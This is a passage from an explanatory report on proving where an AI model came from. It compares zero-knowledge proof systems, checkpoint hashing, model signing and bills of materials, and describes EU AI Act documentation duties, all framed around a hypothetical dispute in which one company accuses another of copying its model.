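| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
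| zkLLM | one pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Attestable | generated text | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
| VeriLoRA | one step of LoRA fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | a model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The computing time required is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token for a 32-billion-weight model, or about 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens. That rate is 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, but part of the gain comes from a faster processor, and *Sable*'s method doesn't yet hide the weights. Song's own system checks only random samples of the calculation to save work. At its default settings, it accepts an answer even if just under half of the computation was wrong. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as using a cheaper model, affect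 much more than half.

Proofs attached to customers' answers would help in Birch's case, because a court's expert has to check that the disclosed weights are the ones in service. If the expert tests the weights that match Birch's commitment, the proofs would show that Birch uses those weights to answer customers, but not where the weights came from.

Proving the training computation itself still takes far too long. Even for LoRA fine-tuning, at three minutes a step, 100,000 steps would take about 208 days to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving how well a committed model performs on an auditor's questions. The paper calls this a proof of training, but a stolen model would pass as easily as one trained legitimately.

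### What would clear Birch?

The most convincing record is one that Birch couldn't have written after the accusation. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer publish a single hash covering all the checkpoints from each pass through the data. If Birch did this during training, it couldn't replace a checkpoint later without changing the hash. A verifier could then generate the starting weights from Birch's seed, rerun training for the first interval, the intervals with the largest changes and some random ones, and follow the record through every later stage to the file in service. Each later stage, such as quantisation, needs its own entry, because Birch could otherwise present genuine records of a different model.

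The verifier should still compare Birch's checkpoints with Alder's model, as Huawei's could be compared with Qwen. If Birch copied the weights and forged its early history, a match should appear suddenly at some point in the record. The comparison takes little compute and relies on Birch's honesty only in which files it hands over.

Records are most useful where tests on weights are weak. If Alder instead accuses Birch of distillation, the record shows exactly which text Birch trained on. If Birch left any text out of an interval the verifier checks, a repeat of that interval will fail. But a hash doesn't show who wrote the text, so Birch could paraphrase a million of Alder's answers, label them as its own synthetic data, and pass every repeat. To detect this, the verifier would have to compare the text with Alder's logs.

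Alder's records need checking too, since an accuser can also lie about a model's history. Shang and colleagues assume that model-sharing platforms keep each parent model's starting weights, so that a claimant can't alter the weights to support a false claim.

Someone who steals a model will not keep honest records of the theft. But if Birch had no records to show, Alder couldn't conclude much from that unless developers normally kept such records or the law required them to.

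### Who keeps such records in 2026?

Signing has made the most progress. CoSAI reports that every model Nvidia has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when authors upload them. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature". On Hugging Face, even naming a model's parent is optional.

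Bills of materials are less settled. IBM has released machine-readable details of the Granite 4.0 models and their data as a first step, and says the standards are still evolving. When OMS came out in 2025, its developers were planning to add training data and hardware details to the signed file. Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers could require a bill of materials and combine it with technical tests, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to keep one.

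Proofs of training and of answers are still mostly at the research stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers, and rated the technique "Requires R&D".

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation covering the training process and the origin of the data, and to give it to the authorities on request. It doesn't require signed files, saved checkpoints or training that others can repeat. A company that modifies someone else's model is expected to document only its own changes. Providers of open models are exempt from the technical documentation unless the models pose a systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data. The Act gives Alder no right to see Birch's documentation, so Alder would have to ask a court for it or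 persuade the authorities to investigate.
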